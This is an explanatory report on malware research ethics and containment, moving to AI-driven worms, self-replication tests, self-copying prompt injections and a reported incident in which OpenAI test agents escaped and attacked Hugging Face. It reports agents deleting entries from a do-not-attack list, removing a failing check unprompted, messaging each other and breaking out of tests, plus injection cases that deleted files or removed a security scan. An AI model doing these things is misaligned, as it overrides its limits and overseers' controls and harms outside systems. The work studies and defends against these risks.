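The two sides disagree even about what counts as creating malware. Everyone accepts that writing a new malicious program counts, but not that repacking an existing one does. A packer is a tool that compresses a program, and criminals use packers to make known malware look different to a scanner. One side says repacking creates nothing because the repacked specimen does nothing new. The other replies that if the specimen is a virus that spreads by copying its own file, every later copy will be in the new form, so it is a new variant.

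| Reason to create a specimen | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| It tests detection of unknown malware | Testers can freeze a product and try it on malware that appears later | This doesn't work for products that depend on online services |
| Repacking known malware imitates criminals | Testers can wait for criminals to do it, and if they never do, the test is unrealistic | Repacking gives an answer sooner |
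| Ten packers turn 1,000 specimens into 10,000 | There are still only 1,000 different programs | None |
| Testers need specimens that did not come from the companies they are testing | They can collect their own or use an independent source | Some testers lack the resources |
| A new technique can test a broad claim, such as blocking every program that records keystrokes | Criminals may never use the technique, and developing it may be dangerous | Early defences might keep the threat from emerging |

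The objectors' best argument is that real malware is plentiful. AMTSO says that researchers found more than 45,000 unique specimens a day in 2009. Two days' worth would have exceeded the total of 80,000 viruses that Cluley gave in 2003, although one virus can account for many different files. With so many specimens available, saving money or enlarging a collection is a poor reason for a tester to make new ones. By contrast, Hubinger and colleagues proposed training deceptive AI models in 2023 because they had almost no natural examples to study.

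The case for creating malware is strongest for new techniques, because testers cannot collect examples of something no criminal has tried. Specimens that use new techniques would also be the most useful to criminals. Both sides agree that these specimens could guide malware authors and that testers should never disclose them publicly. Objectors see a particularly high risk in specimens that copy themselves. Testers can often leave that feature out. For example, a program that records keystrokes doesn't need to spread for a tester to check whether a scanner detects it.

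### A harmless substitute

Some tests need no malware. Ordinary customers used to ask antivirus researchers for viruses so they could check that their software was working. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) compares using a real virus for this to setting fire to an office dustbin to test the smoke detector.

CARO members therefore made a harmless file in the early 1990s, which EICAR published. The EICAR test file consists of 68 ordinary characters, so a customer can type it into a text editor. It is a working program for the old DOS operating system that only displays a line of text identifying itself. Most antivirus companies have agreed to make their scanners react to it much as they would to a virus.

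The original definition of the EICAR test file was too loose. A scanner was supposed to recognise any file that began with the 68 characters, whatever came after them. Somebody then wrote a worm that started with the same characters, and many products reported it as the test file. In 2003 EICAR tightened the definition to allow no more than 128 characters in total, with only spaces and similar blank characters after the original 68.

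AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016) explains that the file can show whether a scanner is running, what warning a user will see and whether an alert reaches the system administrator. A company can also use it to rehearse its response to an infection. But the file does not show how well the scanner finds real malware, because a scanner could recognise those 68 characters and still miss every real virus.

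More realistic substitutes for malware have had problems too. Spycar was a set of harmless programs that imitated the behaviour of spyware to test whether security products would detect it. Antivirus companies could add signatures for Spycar, so a product could pass without being able to detect the same behaviour in real spyware. AMTSO doubts that a simulation can ever be realistic enough to test detection without being malware. Testers who need that much realism have to use real malware.

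## How do malware laboratories contain what they study?

When the University of Calgary taught a virus-writing course in autumn 2003, despite the antivirus industry's objections, it completely isolated the room where students worked so that their malware couldn't escape. Isolation works for programs written as exercises, but a lot of criminal malware does very little until it can reach its operator over the internet, so researchers who study it have to decide how much contact to allow.

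### The Calgary laboratory

*Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004) describes a virus laboratory from opening to shutdown. Aycock and Barker thought earlier accounts of such laboratories had concentrated too much on equipment. Locks and firewalls can't stop a student authorised to work there from writing a virus at home, so they combined legal, ethical, social, behavioural and technical safeguards.

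Before students could enter the laboratory, they spent roughly a tenth of the course on law and another tenth on ethics. They also had to sign an agreement, written by the university's lawyers, to follow the laboratory's rules and handle their code properly. Anyone who didn't want to sign could move to another course.

The social safeguard was peer pressure. Students worked in pairs, and both partners had to enter their passwords before either could use a computer. They were jointly responsible for whatever happened in that session, so a student who wanted to misuse the laboratory needed an accomplice.

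The rules of behaviour were first adapted from Canadian guidelines for biohazard laboratories, because biologists and chemists had decades of experience with dangerous material. People had to enter one at a time with their own key cards, which left a record of who was inside. Bright tape on the floor near the door marked the "media line", which no phone, laptop, disk or USB stick could cross, even switched off. People left these items in a bookcase by the door. The rules applied to staff too, and Aycock, who taught the course, took out his phone on the way in.

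Aycock and Barker first planned to let students bring disks in as long as the disks never left, but dropped this after reviewers objected. Fred Cohen was among those who commented on the plans. Printouts were also contentious. Students needed them to find bugs, so the final rules allowed printing but required students to put unwanted pages in a locked cabinet for shredding.

The laboratory had brick walls, one door and no working network connection. The only data cables leaving it carried pictures from two cameras. Staff padlocked the computers to the tables and disabled their spare ports. Students ran their programs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one. The simulated computers, the real ones and the server all ran different operating systems, so a virus that broke out of the simulation would have had trouble spreading further.

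Students also had to give any malicious or self-copying code at least one mechanism to stop it from working outside the laboratory's computers or after December 2003. That gave each program a life of a few months at most, far shorter than Stuxnet's. But the rule depended on students writing that mechanism correctly, and Morris had made a mistake in the limit he wrote for his own program. A thief could also delete the mechanism, so it was mainly a backup against accidents.

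Aycock checked the laboratory himself before it opened, because he had not set up the machines and might notice something the technicians had missed. He went through the settings on every computer and took apart two picked at random. The university told its cleaners to stay out.

Another course needed the room the following term, so the laboratory had to close. The students lost their key-card access right after their last assignment was due. Technicians wiped the disks to a Canadian police standard and cleared the printer's memory. The wiping software did not run on the server, so they connected its disks to one of the students' computers and wiped them there. The department kept the camera images and signed agreements in a safe.

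The lack of a network connection guarded against escape, the media line and paired logins against release, and the locks and cameras against theft. The weak point was the plan for an escape, which Aycock and Barker admitted covered only forensics, the work of establishing what had happened. They would have tried to warn antivirus companies, but they could not be sure of reaching the right people in time, and the warning about the Morris worm had arrived too late to help.

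Aycock and Barker also had no measure of how well the non-technical safeguards worked. The few maintenance problems had nothing to do with security, but the safeguards had been tested with only one class for one term. They hoped their work would lead to a standard for secure computer laboratories like the one biologists already had.

### The trade-off between realism and safety

A virus written for a class can do everything its author intended in a lab cut off from the internet. A bot, the program that runs on each infected machine in a botnet, usually needs an internet connection to work fully because it receives its commands from a remote server.

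*GQ* (Kreibich, Weaver and colleagues, 2011) describes the dilemma of how much network access to give a bot under study. If researchers isolate it completely, it cannot receive commands and will almost certainly not behave as it would on a victim's computer. But if they connect it freely, it may harm outsiders by sending spam, flooding websites with traffic or helping criminals hide.

Their answer was GQ, a system for running infected computers that they had operated for six years. All traffic between these computers and the internet passes through a gateway, and a separate program decides what to do with each connection. It can let the connection through, block it, slow it down, send it somewhere else or change its contents. The researchers work out the rules for a new specimen in steps:

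1. They block everything. Any connection that the specimen tries to open goes to a sink server, which accepts whatever arrives without giving a meaningful reply.
2. They study what has arrived and try to tell requests for orders from attacks.
3. They allow only the traffic they believe is safe, and define it as narrowly as possible. For example, they might allow requests for web pages whose addresses follow one pattern. Allowing all web traffic would go too far, because the bot might also use it to attack websites.
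4. They run the specimen again and adjust the rules, until it can fetch its orders but cannot carry out attacks on anyone outside.

According to one of its activity reports, GQ let a spam bot called Grum make 682 connections to the bot's command server and diverted 144,997 attempts to send mail, so fewer than one connection in 200 reached the internet. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), a study of worms controlled by AI models, also describes blocking outgoing traffic by default, as well as a safeguard against accidentally running the worm outside the laboratory.

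Blocking by default kept the team's machines from taking part in attacks on websites in 2008, when the team was studying a botnet called Storm. Some of Storm's bots relayed orders to others, and published accounts often said that these relays did nothing malicious themselves. The team let the relays pass on orders but sent all their other outgoing traffic to the sink. In June, the researchers noticed file-transfer connections arriving there. Someone higher up in the botnet was trying to use the relays to log in to websites and insert malicious code into their pages. If the team had relied on the published accounts and set looser rules, those connections would have reached the websites.

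The following year, the researchers misjudged a bot called Waledac. It stopped working when it tried to send mail through Google and did not receive the server's usual greeting, so they let a single test message through. Their machines then appeared on a public blacklist of suspected spammers, because the bots introduced themselves to mail servers with an odd word, "wergvan", which Google had recognised and reported. There is no sign that the message hurt anyone, but the team had not known what it would give away. They stopped allowing even test messages that looked harmless, and later built a stand-in mail server that could fetch a real server's greeting and pass it to the bot.

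Laboratories face a similar trade-off in deciding how long to run a specimen. Some of the worms that GQ caught in early 2006 infected another machine within about five seconds, but the slowest took more than seven minutes. In *SoK*, a 2024 guide to running malware in test environments, Alrawi, Wong and colleagues stopped each of their 1,471 specimens after two minutes, partly to limit any attack on other systems. They cite research suggesting that two minutes is enough for most purposes, though it would have been too short to see GQ's slowest worms spread.

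Malware can also behave differently if it detects that it is in a laboratory, as Marcus Hutchins suspected of WannaCry. Many bots stop working if they detect a virtual machine, so GQ can run them on real computers and then reinstall the operating system, which takes about six minutes.

GQ's makers acknowledge its limits. Working out the rules took a lot of manual effort, and the system could not verify in advance that the rules worked as intended. The team also assumed that malware could not break out of a virtual machine. If that assumption were wrong, a specimen might bypass controls that worked perfectly on ordinary network traffic.

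### Why Botlab stopped taking new specimens

*Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab*, by John, Moshchuk and colleagues at the University of Washington, had already reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It describes Botlab, a system that ran captured bots to learn what spam they sent. Botlab diverted the bots' mail to a fake server, blocked connections to commonly attacked services, and limited how much other traffic the bots could send.

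Some bots made containment difficult. MegaD, for example, first sent a test message to a mail server run by its operators. That server returned an identification number, which the bot passed to its command server, and the bot received no further orders until the command server had confirmed the delivery. Botlab's staff could not study MegaD without letting those test messages out.

The team had hoped to automate the whole process, but soon decided that a person had to judge whether each new kind of traffic was safe. This was getting harder as more botnets encrypted their messages. Bots could also update themselves, so traffic that had been harmless might become harmful.

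John and colleagues imagined a botnet in which the same message would be an order to a machine already running the bot and would exploit a flaw in any other machine. Botlab could not safely send anything to such a botnet, because it would have no way to determine which kind of machine would receive the message. Even with an ordinary botnet, a harmless-looking message might trigger an attack by bots elsewhere.

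John and colleagues therefore stopped collecting and testing new bots, and stopped running Storm, which had to communicate with many other machines. They let each remaining bot contact only the command server it was already using, and planned to cut it off once that server moved. Because some existing bots kept running, Kreibich and colleagues went too far when they later wrote that Botlab's researchers had "ceased pursuing their study". But John and colleagues did suspect that a determined opponent could make it impossible to do effective botnet research safely.

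The two teams disagreed less than this suggests. Both thought criminals could design a bot that no laboratory could safely get to work as intended. Kreibich and colleagues argued that such a bot would spoil the experiment without harming anyone, since researchers could keep blocking whatever they did not understand. They expected blocking to work until orders and attacks became impossible to tell apart, the situation John and colleagues had imagined. Until then, safety depends on people correctly judging what they let out, and the Waledac message shows that even a careful team can get this wrong.

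Other researchers avoid the problem by imitating the bots' command servers inside a closed network, so nothing can reach machines outside it. One group ran thousands of bots at once this way. A convincing imitation takes a lot of work to build, though, and researchers cannot learn from it what orders the real criminals would have sent.

### What researchers say about their precautions

The papers on GQ and Botlab describe containment in detail, but many others from the same period did not. *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 36 papers from 2006 to 2011 whose authors had used data from running malware. Kreibich and Paxson, two of GQ's makers, were among the co-authors. Containment was relevant to 28 of the papers, and 71 per cent of those did not say what precautions the researchers had taken. The percentages that Rossow and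 colleagues report work out as follows:

| | Leading conferences | Other venues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers where containment was relevant | 11 | 17 | 28 |
| Used containment | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Stated that they used none | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Did not say | 7 | 13 | 20 |

Papers at the leading conferences did slightly better, but with so few papers the difference could easily be chance. Rossow and colleagues also found no clear advantage for these conferences across the ten criteria they considered most important.

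Some of the 20 teams whose papers did not describe containment may still have had excellent containment. Rossow and colleagues suggest that deadlines and page limits lead researchers to leave such details out. When a paper was unclear, Rossow's team looked for technical reports that might explain the set-up, but did not contact the researchers who wrote it. Readers could not tell which teams had excellent containment, and the papers were published without that information.

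Rossow and colleagues recommended that researchers consider giving malware internet access, because it makes experiments more realistic. They asked researchers who allow it to describe their containment and, at a minimum, to divert spam and attempted infections and stop floods of traffic. Ideally, researchers would also report any breaches.

Alrawi and colleagues later reviewed 84 papers from about two decades. Safety or ethics was discussed in 46 per cent of the papers on detecting malware, 35 per cent of those observing how malware behaves, and none of those on malware that tries to evade analysis. These figures don't establish whether practice improved after 2012, because many of the papers are older than that and a paper can discuss ethics without describing containment. But they give no reason to think that describing precautions had become routine.

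Conference rules have changed more clearly. *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, by Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, traces the first proposals for ethical standards in the field to 2009, when network researchers were debating whether they should infiltrate botnets. The USENIX Security Symposium, one of the four leading security conferences, required an ethics section in submissions for 2025. It rejected more than 20 per cent of submissions in the first round, mainly because they lacked the section.

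For its 2026 conference, USENIX required an ethics appendix of up to one page, normally an analysis of who might be affected by the research. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing or inadequate, and reviewers had to assess the ethics of every submission. USENIX's preliminary rules for 2027 also allow rejection on ethical grounds. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) says conferences have taken up ethics because security researchers often give it too little thought, perhaps not realising what harm their work could do.

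A malware team must now say something about possible harm when it submits a paper to this conference. But the appendix has to suit every kind of security research, so a team might still leave out how it contained its malware. Review also usually comes after the experiment, when any harm has already happened. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 researchers, several of whom feared that too many rules would encourage mere compliance, with people asking a language model to write the section for them.

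### Storing and exchanging specimens

USENIX wants researchers to share the data and programs behind their results, which is awkward when these include malware. It allows exceptions, such as keeping an attack method from criminals until defences are in place. Its separate call for research materials mentions exploits for undisclosed flaws as another possible exception.

More openness would make malware research easier to repeat. Rossow and colleagues found that only 11 per cent of papers listed exactly which specimens the researchers had run. Researchers can solve much of this problem by publishing each specimen's hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that in practice identifies that file alone. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) describes tests on 49 malware specimens and identifies each by its hash instead of redistributing the file. Anyone with access to a collection that holds the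 same specimens can look them up, but nobody can rebuild a program from its hash.

Other teams plan to control access through an institution. *QUT-DV25* (2025), which describes a dataset on malicious Python packages, says any release will go through institutional review and include guidelines for ethical use.

Researchers sometimes need a sample of the malware itself. Zeltser explains in *How to Share Malware Samples With Other Researchers* that the sender usually puts it in an archive file protected by the password "infected". This makes it harder for the recipient to run the malware by accident and helps to get it past antivirus scanners, although some scanners try the password automatically. It gives almost no protection against theft, because everyone in the field knows the password.

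Zeltser prefers the password "malware", partly because researchers may type "infected" out of habit. He also recommends an archive format that can hide the names of the files inside. Neither measure would stop a thief for long. A long random password, sent separately from the archive, would protect the files much better.

Zeltser advises senders to confirm that they are allowed to share the specimen and that the recipient is expecting it. They should also send its hash so that the recipient can check that the right file arrived. Uploading the specimen to a malware-sharing site is often easier than e-mailing it, but it gives other people access too. Most of this advice is about how to send a specimen safely, and little of it is about who should have one. The Virus Test Center's rules were much stricter about who could have specimens.

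Careless handling does limited damage when criminals already have the same malware, but it is much riskier for a specimen that exists only in a laboratory, such as a student's new virus or an exploit for a flaw that nobody has patched. A well-known password gives both kinds of file the same protection.

It is hard to know how often specimens leak from research or company collections. Neither Rossow and colleagues nor Alrawi and colleagues counted leaks, and a lack of published cases would be weak evidence that collections are secure. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so its owner may never notice, and an owner who does notice has reasons to keep quiet. If the specimen originally came from criminals, an investigator might be unable to tell whether a later infection came from the laboratory's copy or the criminals' own. The public learned that the NSA had lost control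 of EternalBlue only because the Shadow Brokers chose to publish it.

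## Can AI models spread the way worms do?

The worms in the earlier cases carried a fixed set of attacks that their programmers had chosen. In June 2026, Jonas Guan of the University of Toronto and colleagues reported on a worm that used an AI model to devise its attacks as it went. It spread through most of a sealed test network without human help, but it was far slower than earlier worms, and the network had no active defences.

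### The Toronto experiment

The worm that Guan and colleagues describe in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* was an agent running on an open-weight model published in 2025, which the team did not retrain. The model fits on a single graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models.

The test network had 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and small connected devices such as cameras. The team gave every machine at least one security flaw of a kind common in real companies, and installed no antivirus software. In each of 15 runs, they started one copy of the worm on an attacking machine and let it work for seven days.

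On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines (70 per cent of the network) and started a working copy of itself on 20.4 of them (62 per cent of the network). The paper gives the first percentage as 73.8, but that appears to be 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws the worm correctly identified. In two runs, the worm reached a seventh generation of copies.

Only 44 per cent of the worm's attempts to take over a machine succeeded, and most failures came from mistakes in the attack code that the model wrote. The worm made up for this by trying again. If a machine resisted one copy, another could attack it later in a different way.

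The worm could use flaws that the model had never encountered in training. Three of the machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the training had ended. The team gave the worm access to published information about these flaws, and it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

People still did an important part of the work. The model kept making errors when it tried to install new copies of the worm, so the team wrote tools for that step.

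In these runs, the worm also copied only its own program, not the model, to the machines it broke into. Every copy sent its requests to a shared pool of 30 GPUs, because the team did not have enough to give each test network its own. The team tested copying the model only in a separate experiment, in which it gave the worm administrator passwords so that the worm did not have to break in. The worm installed the model on the new machine and started a copy of itself there in 22 of 32 attempts.

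### How fast it spread

Going from one machine to 20.4 in seven days took about 4.35 doublings, or one about every 39 hours on average. The number of machines infected by SQL Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, about 16,000 times as fast.

The Toronto worm was slow because it needed hundreds of requests to the model for each machine it attacked. It spread at a fairly steady rate at first, reached half the network after about five days, and then levelled off as the easier targets ran out. The growth was not exponential, probably in part because all the copies shared the same GPUs, which could handle only about ten requests at a time for each run. In the equation that describes Slammer, by contrast, every new copy adds to the speed of the outbreak. A worm that captured more GPUs as it spread might accelerate, but one that started with a single GPU might be even slower than the Toronto worm.

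A slow worm gives defenders time to respond. Five days is long enough to notice an intrusion and disconnect machines. But defenders also need to know what to block, which is harder than it was with Slammer if the worm can look for another way in.

Many owners also take longer to install patches than this worm might need to spread. If it could keep doubling every 39 hours on a much larger network, it would go from one machine to 75,000, Slammer's total, in about 26 days. WannaCry still found many unpatched computers two months after the patch came out. The 26-day figure assumes that the worm would keep finding poorly defended targets and enough GPUs, which nobody has shown.

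Some defences work without anyone knowing which flaw the worm will use. Guan and colleagues recommend dividing a network into sections, so that an infected machine can reach only a few others, and making users prove their identity for each request. Their own network had neither defence, and every machine could reach every other, which they describe as the worst case.

### Keeping the worm in the laboratory

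Once the worm had full control of a virtual machine, it could switch off any safeguard inside it. The team therefore put the main limits in the software that ran the virtual machines, which the worm could not reach. There were four layers:

- A filter blocked all outgoing traffic except a few types that the team had allowed.
- A substitute for the internet supplied stored copies of software that the worm might try to download.
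- The laboratory's own servers could not open connections to the outside.
- Before starting, each copy had to get a permit from a service in the laboratory, which refused any computer outside the test network.

The permit was meant to stop a researcher from accidentally starting the worm on a laptop. Like the stopping mechanisms in the Calgary students' viruses, it offered little protection against theft.

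The team had good reason not to rely on safeguards within the worm, since it sometimes rewrote its own code. They had given it a list of machines that it must not attack, but it sometimes found the list and deleted the address of the machine it was about to target. In early experiments, a check that the worm was running inside a virtual machine wrongly failed on two operating systems, so new copies shut down as soon as they started. On several occasions, the copy that had launched them read the error message, removed the check and tried again, though nobody had told it to.

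In each of these edits, the agent removed an obstacle to the task it had been given, and the outer limits held. The edits don't show that the model was trying to escape from the laboratory, but they do show that an agent that can edit files may change a rule that gets in its way, even if its makers wrote the rule correctly. Stuxnet did not have this weakness, because only a person could change its rules about which equipment to attack.

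In one run, the researchers accidentally packaged the worm with a file containing administrator passwords for the whole test network. The passwords did not work on anything outside that network, but the worm found them and spread much faster within it. After 80 hours the team shut down the copies by hand but missed one, which still had the passwords and infected the network again. John Walker had worried that a missed copy would do the same when colleagues proposed hunting down every copy of ANIMAL. The team left this run out of its results.

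A review after the experiments found a small gap in the containment. An infected machine could have sent one-way messages with a forged address to a few services on its host computer. The team considered the risk low and recommended a stricter rule for future tests. It also acknowledged that its virtual machines were less hardened than those of large cloud companies. It wants independent experts to check containment plans for such research against minimum standards for isolation, monitoring and emergency shutdown, separately from any review of the scientific results.

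Before publishing, the researchers consulted their university and informed several Canadian government bodies. The paper omits details of how the agent worked, and the researchers had not designed it to hide from defenders. They plan to release the test network publicly but to share the worm only with researchers the university has vetted. This restriction resembles the Virus Test Center's old rules on sharing specimens.

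### Other tests of self-copying

Xudong Pan and colleagues had already tested whether AI systems could copy themselves when they didn't have to break into anything. Their paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), reports ten trials for each of 32 systems. Eleven systems succeeded at least once, and two succeeded in seven of their ten trials. One of those two used a model with only 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. Systems with stronger language and coding skills tended to do better. Pan and colleagues concluded from the models' release dates that some might have had this ability as early as June 2024.

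The UK AI Security Institute's benchmark RepliBench (2025), by Sidney Black and colleagues, also tests replication. Guan and colleagues say such benchmarks test whether an agent can obtain computing power, copy code or model weights, start a new copy and keep its access. They list RepliBench among earlier studies that dismissed smaller open-weight models as too weak to pose a serious replication threat. They think such studies underestimated these models by giving them too little supporting information and software. Their own result supports this, and it also means that testing a model alone may not reveal what someone could build with it.

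*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, 2026) describes a later experiment in which an agent had to find a flaw in another computer, break in, transfer its model weights and check that the copy responded. Excluding runs in which the model refused, an open-weight model with 122 billion parameters completed all these steps in 9 of 47 runs. It gained full control of the target in about 30 runs, but the helper agent it started there found the model files in only about 12. A smaller model that ran on one GPU gained full control in 9 of 25 runs but never produced a working copy.

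| Test | Did the agent have to break in? | Did it copy the model? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | No | Yes | 11 of 32 systems succeeded at least once |
| Palisade Research, larger model | Yes | Yes | 9 of 47 runs |
| Guan and colleagues, main runs | Yes | No | 20.4 of 33 machines on average |
| Guan and colleagues, separate test | No | Yes | 22 of 32 attempts |

The results are not directly comparable, because the tasks differed and the researchers gave the models different amounts of help. But copying a model to a machine the agent already controls is clearly easier than carrying out every step of replication. All of these tests measure whether a model can copy itself when told to, not whether it would do so unprompted.

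Unlike the Toronto team, Palisade Research released its prompts and set-up scripts, so other researchers can repeat the experiment without asking permission. This makes the result much easier to check, but it also gives anyone with bad intentions a starting point. Antivirus researchers had the same disagreement about sharing specimens, but it is harder to settle for AI models because people will probably be able to run the same code with better models later.

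Newer models may also need less help. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) tested whether models could write a self-copying program themselves. Five flagship models and two open-weight ones wrote programs that could still reproduce two generations later. None of the 18 smaller models that the researchers ran on their own equipment did. The two successful open-weight models had 27 billion and 31 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the larger one takes up 62 gigabytes, so its weights would fit on a GPU like those in the Toronto test, which had at least 80 gigabytes of memory.

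### What the test networks left out

The Toronto worm could find a flaw on every machine because the researchers had put one there. On a real network, many machines would have no flaw it could use, and it would waste time attacking them. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable, and a failed attack took as long as a successful one, the worm would need roughly ten times as long to infect the same number. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that they tested whether the worm could exploit realistic flaws but did not test whether it could find a few weak machines among many secure ones.

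The experiment also didn't test the worm against defenders. The worm left recognisable traces, such as reusing the same stolen passwords on different machines, and ordinary security software might have caught it early. The team replies that an attacker could use the same model to help hide these traces. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test whether the model can hide from people who are actively looking, which is a different skill from breaking into an unguarded computer.

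The need for GPUs is another obstacle. Guan and colleagues estimate that 15 million to 20 million datacentre GPUs were shipped in four years, and that most have enough memory for their model. Many are in large cloud companies' datacentres, and a hospital or shipping firm may have few or none. The worm partly gets around this by having infected machines without a GPU send their requests to an infected machine that has one. But defenders could look for that traffic and disconnect the machines that run the model.

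The researchers say that removing a single machine would not stop the worm, since other copies could take over its work. They did not test this claim in their main runs, because all requests to the model passed back along the chain of infected machines to the first attacking machine, which sent them to the shared pool. Disconnecting that first machine would have cut off every copy from the model.

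Moving the model is also much harder than moving an ordinary worm. Model weights of 62 gigabytes are about 150 million times as large as the 404-byte packet that carried the Slammer worm. A large transfer takes time and may attract attention, though a worm could avoid the transfer if the weights were already on the target or if it used a model running elsewhere.

These objections are good reasons not to expect an outbreak like the one in the test at an ordinary company. They don't show that such a worm is impossible, and several would weaken as models improved. Satoshi Matsuoka warns in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* against treating a controlled demonstration as evidence of uncontrolled spread on the public internet. The Toronto experiment shows that an AI model can keep a worm spreading under favourable conditions, but it gives little idea of how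 far a worm would spread in other conditions.

### Instructions that copy themselves

AI agents can also pass on harmful behaviour without copying a program or a model. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an e-mail or a web page, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. If the instructions also tell the agent to repeat them in whatever it writes, they may reach another agent.

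OpenAI reported such instructions on 25 September 2026. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), the company had found them in June with GPT-Red, which automatically searches for ways to attack OpenAI's models. *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (CBINEWS, 2026) describes the simplest example. A user asked an agent to reply to an e-mail from a personal trainer's assistant and arrange a session. Hidden text in the e-mail told the agent to answer only in Spanish and to quote the whole message at the end. The agent did both, so its reply contained the hidden instructions too.

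Other examples were more harmful. In one, a fake system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In another, an injection led an agent to remove a security scan from a software build script. All of this happened in simulations, and OpenAI said it had seen no effects outside them. The examples also show only a single agent copying the instructions into its own output, so they cannot be used to estimate how far such an attack would spread through a chain of agents.

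OpenAI said it published the finding because this type of attack was new, but the basic idea was older. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* traces research on self-perpetuating prompt injections back to at least 2024. Guan and colleagues cite a 2025 demonstration in which a self-copying prompt spread between AI email assistants. In July 2026, Willison described an attack that Håkon Måløy had found on Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot in Word. Copilot could copy hidden instructions from a source document into the one a user was writing, and that document could then pass them on. This kind of spread depends on people reusing the documents, much as the Melissa and ILOVEYOU worms depended on people opening attachments.

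Gupta's *AI Agents Can Infect Each Other* reports that researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL found in August 2026 that self-copying instructions could also spread through the files agents use as memory. Replacing an agent's model would not remove the instructions if the files stayed in place. Gupta also describes a separate Anthropic test in which copies of the company's model Claude had conflicting goals and used self-copying malware against one another, though neither case was an attack in the wild.

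Such instructions eventually stop spreading if each infected agent passes them to fewer than one other agent on average. But two kinds of agents can together sustain an outbreak that neither could sustain alone. Suppose each infected agent infects an average of 0.6 agents of its own kind and 0.5 of the other kind. Within one kind alone, 100 infections would lead to about 60 more, then 36, and the outbreak would soon fade. When the two kinds are connected, each infection leads to an average of 1.1 others, so the outbreak grows.

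Matsuoka gives a similar example in which the number of new infections is multiplied by 1.092 each round, making it about 2.4 times as large after ten rounds. Isolating agents from one another and limiting what they keep in memory reduces the factor to 0.381, so 100 infections would lead to about 38, then 15, then 6. The values are hypothetical, but they show that defenders can end an outbreak without blocking every injection.

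OpenAI is now training its models against self-copying instructions. Cross also suggests treating everything an agent retrieves as untrusted, checking an agent's output before another agent reads it, and requiring a person to approve bulk messages. These measures may work well against instructions written in plain text. The Cooperative AI Foundation cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues that found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents is currently easy to limit. But it also cites work by Weckbecker and colleagues on spread through subliminal associations. This would be much harder to filter because no visible instruction needs to pass between agents.

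## Have AI systems already escaped from tests?

In the self-copying experiments, researchers had told the agents to spread. In 2026, however, agents reached real computers on the internet and broke into some of them, though nobody had told them to leave their tests. In the largest case, in July, about 700 agents being tested at OpenAI took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. In their main statements, the organisations that ran these tests do not report that any model's weights left its developer's control or that any copy kept running outside it.

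Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, divides rogue activity by AI systems into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and infiltration. An agent breaks in when it enters someone else's system without permission, and breaks out when it gets past the limits of its test environment. It can break in without breaking out if the testers have left it connected to the internet. A full escape would put a working copy of the model where its developer could not shut it down. Infiltration may mean gaining a lasting place inside an organisation, for example by posing as a trusted contributor.

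### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a platform where people publish AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an AI agent had compromised its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can exploit software flaws. To find the limit of its models' abilities, it had turned off the filters that normally block such work. The test machines had no direct internet connection, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. But the agents could install software through an internal service that had internet access, and they got online by exploiting previously unknown flaws in it. The Toronto worm's test network had given its agents stored copies of software instead.

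OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, traces the problem back to May:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the software service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an internal team notices forbidden access |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test that is misusing the service, and they let it continue |
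| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocks the service out, and staff find that it has been compromised |
| 7 July | Tests resume after repairs |
| 8 July | Agents get back online |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a wider investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |

OpenAI learned of the break-in nine days after it began and 55 days after its agents first reached the internet. On 17 July, it had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

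Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signals. OpenAI accepts that some should have led to an earlier response. The people in charge of the July repairs did not understand that agents had been exchanging messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the company's system for monitoring models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of the system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

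The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts at four other services and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

### What the outside investigators found

At first it was not clear how many agents were involved. OpenAI invited in two staff members from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents made contact through an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. OpenAI did not give a number in its own report but accepted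 METR's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

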